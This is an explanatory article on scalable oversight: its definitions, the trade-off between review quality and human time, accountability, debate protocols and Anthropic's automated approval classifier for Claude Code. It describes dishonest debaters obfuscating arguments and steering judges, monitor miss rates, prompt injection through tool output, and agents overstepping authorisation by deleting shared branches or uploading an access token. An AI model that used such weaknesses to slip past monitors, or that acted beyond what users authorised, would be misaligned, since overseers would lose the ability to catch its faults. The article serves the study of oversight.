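# Scalable oversight and the trade-off between accountability and human effort

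## What oversight quality, accountability and effort mean, and how they can conflict

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can reliably judge the work of AI systems when they lack the time or knowledge to check it unaided. Most of its methods use other AI systems to help. A model may write a critique, which lists faults in an output for a human reviewer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. An automated check, which is a model that approves or blocks another system's actions, may replace a human approver. The resulting judgements serve as labels and reward signals that a model learns from in training, and as approvals for actions such as running a command or changing code in deployment.

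Organisations use scalable oversight methods to save human time, and they also hope the methods will keep AI systems accountable. Researchers disagree about whether the methods can do both, partly because some of the terms they use have more than one meaning.

### Two definitions of scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" to the field. The paper sorts the causes of accidents in machine learning into five research problems. Scalable oversight is the one in which designers know the right objective, or could learn it by asking a person, but cannot practically evaluate it often. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its training would reward whatever would please the user after a few hours of inspecting the result in detail. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so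 the designers use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can score well on that signal by covering up the mess.

Amodei and his co-authors proposed making better use of limited human evaluation by combining a few careful evaluations with frequent measurements of an imperfect substitute. In one version, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts, but the designers score it on all of them. They suggested starting with simple control tasks in which the reward is visible on a random 10% of attempts. The problem can arise even if the robot is no cleverer than the user, who can tell a clean office from a dirty one but lacks the time to check every attempt.

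In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem differently, as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Competence is the scarce resource in this definition. They wanted supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model knows things its supervisors don't or is deliberately misleading them.

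The two definitions differ in how much they expect extra effort to help. If reviewers lack only time, an extra hour of review always helps, and researchers can test a shortcut by comparing its verdicts with those of a long, careful review. If reviewers lack competence, the extra hour may achieve nothing, and the long review is no longer a trustworthy standard of comparison. Bowman and his co-authors avoided this problem in their experiment by studying people who lacked knowledge that was available elsewhere.

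Later work tends to merge these definitions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with asking how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, which is much closer to the 2022 wording. Bowman and colleagues also cite the 2016 paper for their own definition. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) separates the two concerns, tracing scalable oversight to both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. The distinction matters because evidence that a method saves time on work people can judge is weak evidence that it would work on tasks they cannot.

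### Shlegeris's argument that the problem is one of quantity

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that the more central case is a system that takes a great many actions, each of which people could eventually understand, but only by spending a prohibitive amount of time. He thought researchers had mistakenly focused on an extremely powerful system whose actions have properties too subtle for any human to grasp.

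He gave two reasons. First, any project that oversees many actions has to set an oversight budget, the human time available for judging one action, and it will be far smaller than the resources of the whole project. This budget determines how subtle a fault the reviewers can detect. Second, he thought much of the risk comes from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He found it implausible that reviewers would miss a dangerous action by such a model if they could spend the entire project's budget on it, but very plausible that they would miss it with the budget they would actually have.

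In an example from the discussion under the post, someone tells an AI system to fix a bug. The system writes code, runs tests in a closed-off environment and submits the change. A reviewer must then rate the change and decide whether it introduces a security hole. With enough time, the reviewer can read the record of everything the system did, the tests and the relevant parts of the code base. The reviewer has to know how good the submitted fix is, but not what the best possible fix would be.

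Shlegeris conceded that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions. If judging an action would cost more than the whole project, it makes no practical difference whether the judgement is unaffordable or impossible. In less extreme cases, his framing changes what researchers should prepare for. If larger models learn more from each label, the best training strategy may be to produce far fewer labels and spend far more on each. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*.

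The post is an argument about where the risk lies and contains no measurements. Practice has since moved in the direction the post described. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) judge in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output is in danger of overwhelming human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand.

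### Oversight quality and the quality-cost frontier

Oversight quality here means how well a review process separates bad AI work from good. It has two components. The miss rate is the share of bad items that a reviewer or automated check lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items that it blocks. Comparing review processes requires both rates, because a reviewer who blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but also blocks all the good work.

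Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people and sensors tell a signal from noise, treats the two rates together. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses it to separate sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of item apart, from the response criterion, the tendency to favour one answer. In the standard model, sensitivity is

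d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. A reviewer who misses 20% of bad actions and blocks 10% of good ones has a d′ of about 2.1. So does a reviewer who misses 10% and blocks 20%. The second is stricter and catches more, but is no better at telling good from bad, and someone has to deal with the extra good work that the stricter reviewer blocks.

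Better oversight also takes more human time. The quality-cost frontier is the best oversight quality achievable at each level of human time. An organisation moves along the frontier by adding hours to get better review, or by cutting hours and accepting worse review. A new method pushes the frontier outwards when it gives better review for the same hours, or equally good review for fewer. Shlegeris described pushing out this frontier as the purpose of scalable oversight.

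*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) gives a modest example of improving the trade-off between quality and effort. It studies how to divide a fixed budget of human labels among tasks when nobody knows beforehand where the AI predictions are least reliable. The method learns this as labels come in and directs later labels to where they are most useful. It matched the estimation error of spreading labels evenly with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another.

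AI systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human time. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes that companies report an agent's reliability together with the burden of overseeing it, instead of certifying the agent in isolation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from that work in which two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same 76% reliability target. One system therefore needed about a third more review than the other, a difference that their accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

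Much of the dispute over scalable oversight is about whether a given saving in effort comes from a better method or from lower-quality oversight. A team that halves its review time may be missing more faults without noticing. It can easily count the hours it saved, but its miss rate is harder to measure because the review log doesn't record faults that nobody caught.

### A worked example: 10,000 actions and 60 hours

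Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a week, and its reviewers have 60 hours a week to judge them. That is an average of about 22 seconds per action. If a sound judgement takes 10 minutes, the reviewers can make one for only 360 actions, or 3.6% of the total. Judging every action this carefully would take 1,667 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than forty people.

The company can have its reviewers look briefly at every action. In 22 seconds, they will stop an action that is obviously wrong but approve one whose fault takes ten minutes of reading to find. They will also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a guard system that sends its human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second reviewer is inclined to keep clicking, and a malicious action later in the queue gets through. The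 paper relies on modelling and did not test human reviewers, but it describes a problem that the 22-second average does not show, which is that routine requests use up the attention reviewers need for dangerous ones.

The reviewers can instead judge a sample properly and leave the rest unreviewed. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions are bad. A random sample of 360 will contain three or four of them on average, so even flawless review lets about 96 through. Sampling is much better at revealing that a problem exists. The sample has about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 100, and the company can then look for the others. If there is only one disastrous action, the chance that the sample includes it is 3.6%.

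In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, an AI system produced 2,493 interactions over a lecture period, too many for anyone to review meaningfully in real time. The overseers went through the record afterwards, skipped most of it, and chose interactions they could judge in the time allotted.

The remaining option is to shorten each judgement. If a critique cut the time needed for a sound judgement from 10 minutes to two, the same 60 hours would cover 1,800 actions, or 18%. Covering all 10,000 would require cutting the original 10 minutes roughly 28-fold. These figures assume that faster judgements are as sound as the ten-minute ones, which only experiments can test.

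Companies can mix these approaches, most commonly by having an automated check review every action and escalate suspicious ones to a person. False alarms then take up reviewers' time. If there are 9,900 good actions a week and the check wrongly flags 5% of them, reviewers get 495 harmless cases but have time for only 360. At 2%, they get 198, which leaves time for real problems. No person reviews the bad actions that the check misses.

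Shlegeris distinguished throughput, the number of judgements a process can deliver for a fixed budget at a given quality, from latency, the delay before each judgement arrives. Sixty hours might be enough for the number of cases but still fall short if an agent has to wait until Monday for permission to continue. Reviewing a sample afterwards eases the throughput problem but has high latency, which is tolerable for a clumsy answer to a student and much less so for a deleted database. Late labels also cause problems in training, because methods that update a model as it works do worse when feedback is delayed.

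### Catching errors and answering for them

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European governance that later writers on AI have borrowed from, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is older and narrower than the one people use when they call a system accountable because somebody checks its output. That broader use is about whether bad work gets through, as is everything discussed so far.

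Bovens deliberately kept his definition of accountability narrow. Transparency is not enough, because publishing records does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise them. Good performance is not enough either, although he noted that some writers call a public service accountable when it delivers high quality at low cost. The actor held to account is a person or an organisation. For AI, accountability in this sense means that an identifiable person or body can be made to explain what a system did and to bear the consequences.

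By contrast, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge the effectiveness of human oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. This criterion measures oversight quality, and a process can meet it even if nobody can answer for the results.

Suppose a software company relies on one overworked engineer to approve its agents' code changes, and the engineer misses 40% of the harmful ones. The company moves the engineer to other work and brings in an automated check that misses 15%, with no more false alarms than before. Oversight quality has improved. Later, a change that the check approved wipes a customer's records, and the customer asks why the company allowed it. The engineer never saw the change. The manager who bought the check can produce its score for that change but cannot explain what the code did or why it looked acceptable. The company may well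 bear the consequences by paying compensation, but nobody there can give the explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

Oversight can also provide accountability without good quality. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A reviewer who has 22 seconds to check each action and must sign every approval is in roughly that position. The signatures give the company someone to blame, but they don't lower its miss rate.

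How serious the loss is in the software company's case depends on what a person has to answer for. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, take the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Reviewing each item would defeat the purpose of delegating. They argue that she is still answerable for the rules and limits set beforehand, and for how carefully she inspected the results and revised those rules. Being answerable means that she owes reasons whether or not she was at fault, and it does not by itself make her blameworthy. On this account, the manager in the software company could answer adequately by justifying the choice of check, its known miss rate and the kinds of change it was allowed to approve.

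Bodkin and colleagues set a stricter standard for AI research and development. They regard approval without comprehension as meaningless, and they would have the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an auditor without AI assistance. They do not expect one person to know everything, but every key aspect must be understood by at least one of the people responsible. Accountability and effort conflict most directly here, because understanding the work takes time that the company wanted to save.

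There are three positions on whether accountability can rise while effort falls. The first is that AI help, such as critiques and debate, lets a person judge more work, and judge it better, in less time, while still making the decision themselves. The second is that automated checks should take over routine approvals, such as the permission prompts of coding agents, while people set the limits, handle exceptions and are accountable for the whole system. The third is that people cannot be accountable for work they do not understand, so saving time by understanding less reduces accountability, no matter how many errors the process catches.

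## The case that AI help lets a person check more in less time

People who hold the first position argue that finding a fault in a large piece of work is slow, but confirming one that someone else has pointed out is usually quick. A reviewer might read a long code change for an hour without noticing that one function fails on an empty list. If a colleague names the function and the input, the reviewer can run it and see the failure in a minute. On this view, AI systems should search for faults and people should confirm them, so that fewer faults are missed in the same hours of review.

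People who hold this view also expect humans to keep the final judgment. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that he hopes people will be able to trace any AI answer they rely on back to a point at which a human fully understood why it was correct. They would defer very little to the model, "just using it as a tool to get there".

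*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes large pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. A second AI system reviews the code and claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes what a library call in the trace does. When the first system cites the documentation, the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the change.

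### Critiques, decomposition and debate

A critique is the simplest use of this asymmetry. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to critique summaries by imitating examples. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. A reviewer with a critique can check a short list of claims instead of searching the whole text. But every false item on the list takes time to rule out, and the list doesn't help the reviewer find flaws that the critic left out. Saunders and colleagues also found evidence that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into a critique.

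Decomposition splits a task into questions small enough to judge. For a financial report, a reviewer can check whether each figure matches its source and whether each total adds up. In recursive versions, developers train helper models on easy subproblems and then use them to judge harder ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies two difficulties. A person initially has to combine the answers to the subquestions, and developers have to decide which simpler problems to train the helpers on. Decomposition also doesn't reduce the number of judgements, so a report with a thousand figures still needs a thousand checks unless the reviewer has some way of knowing where to look.

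*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a form of debate in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making statements until a human judge picks a winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to show the judge the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. After training, developers can use the answer without running the debate.

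### How little of a debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. It models a problem as a function f that takes n bits of input and returns 0 or 1. One debater, Alice, argues that the answer is 0, and the other, Bob, argues that it is 1. They take turns writing messages. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the messages, choosing each bit based on those already read. A protocol works if the honest debater can always secure the right verdict, whatever the other one writes. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read in any working protocol. The definition doesn't limit how much the debaters write.

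The main technique in the debate is cross-examination. Suppose we compute f with a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and return one. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The circuit's size is its number of gates, which corresponds roughly to the number of steps in the computation.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, ending with the output.
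2. Bob either accepts her record or gives the number of one gate whose value, he claims, does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own record ends in a 1, he can simply point to the output.
3. The judge reads the gate number, then looks up the value that Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the three values break the gate's rule, or if Bob has pointed to an output of 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

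A circuit with two gates shows why this works. Suppose the inputs are 1, 1 and 0. The first gate takes the AND of the first two inputs, which is 1. The second takes the OR of that result and the third input, which is also 1, so the right answer is 1 and Alice is wrong to argue for 0. She could record the first gate correctly and write 0 for the second, but then the OR gate has an input of 1 and an output of 0. She could instead write 0 for both gates, which makes the second consistent with its inputs, but then the AND gate has two inputs of 1 and an output of 0. In a circuit of any size, a false final output requires at least one gate whose recorded output doesn't match its inputs. A true record has no such gate, so Bob can't find an error when Alice is right.

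Bob's gate number takes log₂(size) bits to read, and the three values take three more. This gives the bound

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size of a circuit for f) + 3.

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. A person checking the computation without help would have to go through about a million steps. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit, so for a circuit with about a trillion gates, the judge reads only 43 bits.

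Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with a debate in which Alice and Bob trace the circuit back from its output, taking turns choosing which input to follow. The judge reads about one bit per layer of gates. That is little to read for a shallow circuit, but for one with a million gates in a thousand layers, the judge must read about 1,000 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

Their main theorem is that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those with a debate query complexity of O(log n), meaning at most some constant times log n. "Efficiently" here means with messages of polynomial length and a judge who needs only polynomial time. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is roughly the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long, provided it also gets some fixed advice for each input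 length.

The proof applies cross-examination to the judge. Alice and Bob hold their original debate, which may be long. Alice then writes out every step a judge would take in assessing it, Bob points to one step, and the actual judge checks only that one. The converse holds because a judge who reads so few bits can only ever look at a polynomial number of places. The debaters can leave out the rest, and a polynomial-size look-up table can replace the judge.

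No protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who reads fewer bits cannot reach every part of the input that could affect the answer. Letting the judge make random choices lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that in practice this means around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That is a little optimistic, since the constant in O(log n) depends on the problem. If assessing the original debate takes n³ gates, the bound for a million-bit input is 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

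### What the theorem leaves open

The number of bits to check does not determine how long the check takes. In the example, 20 of the 23 bits are an address and the other three test a single logic gate. When people judge real work, the dispute is more likely to be about whether a study has a serious flaw or whether a library call is safe, and settling it may take ten minutes and some background reading. If the debaters disputed every one of the company's 10,000 weekly agent actions, its reviewers would still have only seconds for each dispute. The theorem does not determine how many actions the debaters would dispute.

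The judge also learns less than Bowman hoped. Someone who checks one gate learns who won, but not why the whole computation gives its answer. The rules make it possible for a player who lies to lose, which makes the verdict reliable, but only if Bob searched properly.

The machines, meanwhile, do more work than before, because Alice has to produce a record as long as the computation and Bob has to search it for an error. The theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the count stays logarithmic when the debaters have limited power, and whether debates between actual language models come close to it.

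Finally, the judge in the theorem never makes a mistake. When a debate comes down to one step, a judge who is wrong about that step decides the whole debate wrongly. A judge who would misjudge one step in a thousand would be wrong about roughly 1,000 steps in a computation of 2²⁰ steps. If each debate came down to a random step, the judge would decide about one debate in a thousand wrongly. But a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can steer every debate to a step the judge would get wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Irving and Askell's suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Experiments with human judges have so far given mixed results.

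### Obfuscated arguments

Having a machine search for faults so that a person only has to confirm them doesn't help if the machine can't find the fault either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard sub-claims, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, and therefore that the argument has a flaw, but can't find it.

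Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A standard procedure, the Miller-Rabin test, quickly shows that x is not prime. It does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, which is why the RSA encryption system is secure. A dishonest Alice can still argue that x is prime by dividing the numbers below x into intervals and claiming that each contains no factor. Bob has run the test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which. He picks an interval, Alice splits it into smaller ones, and he faces the same problem again.

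If only one of ten parts is false at each stage, and Bob has to guess which one in each of six rounds, he reaches the flaw in about one debate in a million. In the rest, the judge checks a small claim by Alice and correctly finds it true, but the verdict is still wrong.

Alice does not need to know where the flaw is either, so the strategy takes her little effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also appeared on its own in earlier debate experiments, so the problem is not limited to examples from number theory.

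The 2018 proposal treated a debater's failure to refute a claim as good evidence that the claim was true. Obfuscation invalidates that inference. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argued more modestly in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate would still be useful if judges knew when to be unsure and avoided being confidently wrong, even if it could not verify every answer. An organisation that accepts this can use debate to settle some questions, but for the rest it has to either spend more human time or reject the work.

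### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check, given enough time. The other debater can then go through the record with ordinary computing power and point to a bad step. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge does far less. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

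One example is a long legal contract written by an AI system. A misplaced comma in a contract or a law can cost millions, so every passage matters, but no developer can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example. With this protocol, a human rater reads only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

That result assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. To allow for disagreement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had Alice predict how people would divide. They imagine a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice reviews the literature and leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw. She estimates a three-in-four chance that a person would agree with that decision. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

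This version works only if the final answer is not too sensitive to small shifts in human opinion. If the probabilities of human answers move by some amount, the probability of the final answer may move by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument, though it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, and natural logarithms, settling one dispute with K = 1 takes about 20 million judgements. Those constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version would use far fewer judgements.

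People also judge debates only during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues specify that in deployment the debate runs without human feedback, and the system's output stands unless Bob points out a flaw. People have shaped both models' incentives by then, but nobody decides the individual case. The deployed debate is therefore an automated check, although advocates of debate usually stress the human judge.

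The protocol's drawback is the length of the argument it requires. In the pull-request example, the coding system would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach a conclusion by a short route that the model can follow, while the version a person could check is too long for any machine to write out. Debate was attractive partly because the debaters could explore a small part of such an argument without writing out the rest.

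### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, Bob no longer has to locate the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If she named the right direction, she earns a reward in proportion to how inconsistent Bob's successive estimates are. In the last round, Bob's estimate is compared with a human judgement.

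Under these rules, a debater gains little from obfuscation unless she knows something her opponent doesn't. Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

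Bob can also defeat honest arguments by casting a little doubt on many sub-claims at once, so the protocol needs Alice's argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being overturned, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being overturned. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Suppose a conclusion about a drug depends on most studies supporting it, and two thirds do. To reverse the majority, critics would have to discredit one sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. Each supporting study then has a one-in-four chance of being discredited, while the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of 100 claims that must all be true. If one claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then each has a 1% chance of being false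 while the conclusion is again certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument, made of sub-claims she can answer, wins against any estimator, and that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward whether or not her argument is stable. When stability fails, the protocol rejects good work along with bad, which raises the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. In code review, this would push the coding system to supply many overlapping tests, none of which has to be conclusive alone.

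The original preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who have since joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the rewards push Alice towards correct answers but don't ensure the right verdict in each debate. It requires developers to fix Alice's strategy first and then find the best Bob against it, which is harder to arrange in training than a game in which honesty is best against any opponent. The bound on Bob's computation also grows quickly with q, the number of sub-claims in a round. It contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

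### Sampling arguments that no single error can overturn

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) removed several of these restrictions for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, meaning its conclusion depends on too few of its parts. If he can show this, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with odds he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate moves to it. At the end, a person judges the one remaining claim.

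Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob checks a random paper from those she counted as support, and has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false report. Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single false report would reverse the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. He objects instead, and Alice loses. Li and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails if one of those judgements is wrong.

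If an argument has d layers, each with sensitivity ρ (the same quantity as in prover-estimator debate), one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three layers, 99 sub-claims per claim and ρ = 4, the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom. A single run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so about 300 runs catch it with 99% probability. This takes around 300 human judgements instead of nearly a million, and Bob never needs to know where the flaw is.

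Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol in this framework can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that debaters can query but not look inside, because any checker then needs on the order of ρᵈ queries. This count includes both Bob's predictions of what people would say and the judge's rulings, so it sets a minimum for the total work of checking but doesn't determine how much of it people must do. If Bob predicts people's judgements well, he could do most of the sampling himself and bring them only the claims that fail.

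Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, are more sceptical of debate but reach a similar condition. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and that real systems may not meet these requirements. They instead propose that a single untrusted model prove its answer to the judge. This works if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong, because the judge can then spot-check a few of them. In the most efficient version, the number of checks depends on the share of errors the answer can tolerate and not on the length of the work. They suggest creating this tolerance through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

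Many of the claims overseers care about most have no such tolerance. "This code change contains no security hole" is true only if every part of the change is free of holes, and a mathematical proof is valid only if every step is. Random sampling works no better for such claims than it did for finding the one disastrous action among 10,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose handing mathematical sub-claims to software that checks proofs mechanically, but few security questions come in a form that such software can settle. For the others, whether AI help saves human time depends on whether an AI reviewer can find the hole, and whether it still can when the system that wrote the code is more capable than the reviewer.

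## The case for automated approval, with people handling exceptions

Supporters of automated approval doubt that a person can usefully judge every action an AI agent takes, even with help. A coding agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, nearly always to do something harmless, and people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests. Supporters expect leaving routine approvals to a model to save time and catch more bad actions, because people can then concentrate on setting limits and handling exceptions.

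The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, an automated check takes over most approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

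### Approval fatigue

People tend to pay less attention to approval requests the more of them they have approved. This approval fatigue existed before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from the 2010s which found that few users read or understood the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that people accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. With agents, the request may also lack the information a person needs to decide. For example, a prompt to delete a folder doesn't show whether another copy exists.

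Many users respond by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports from users of AI agents and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, someone who approves a routine-looking setup script authorises whatever code it contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish.

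*Oversight Has a Capacity* models how reviewer fatigue would affect safety. In one version, the simulated reviewer judges the first 25 cases perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case until reliability falls to 20%. An automated check scores 125 actions for risk and escalates the riskier ones to the reviewer. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57% when the check escalated every action, but 42% when it escalated 64% of them. A reviewer who could handle 50 cases before tiring did best at an escalation rate of 72%. More human review can therefore make a system less safe if reviewers tire this way, though the fatigue curve is an assumption.

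### How auto mode decides

By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who tired of this could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to configure, or turn off the prompts altogether. Anthropic's internal incident log includes one case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. The agents were trying to complete their tasks but took more initiative than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

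Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the replacement works. Each action goes through up to three tiers:

1. An allowlist lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. Narrow rules that the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter, also apply. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code at all.
2. Claude Code can edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review those edits through version control, which records each change.
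3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is a language model given more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and instructions for working out what the user has authorised. It works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block when in doubt. Actions that pass the filter run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and either confirms the block or clears the action.

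The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the tools' output, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. A separate component screens that output. Without the explanations and output, the classifier can't tell where the agent got a detail. For example, if the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

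In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool outputs. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore let the classifier tell an instruction from an overreach. By default, it treats whatever the user hasn't authorised as forbidden, so a request to "clean up old branches" does not permit the agent to delete shared branches in bulk.

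A block doesn't usually interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, and it may also ask the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present.

### Fewer interruptions and more misses

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how the classifier performed with the fast filter alone and with both stages:

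| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can't catch anything the filter missed. It can only confirm a block or lift it. Lifting a block can correct a false alarm, but it carries some risk of clearing a dangerous action.

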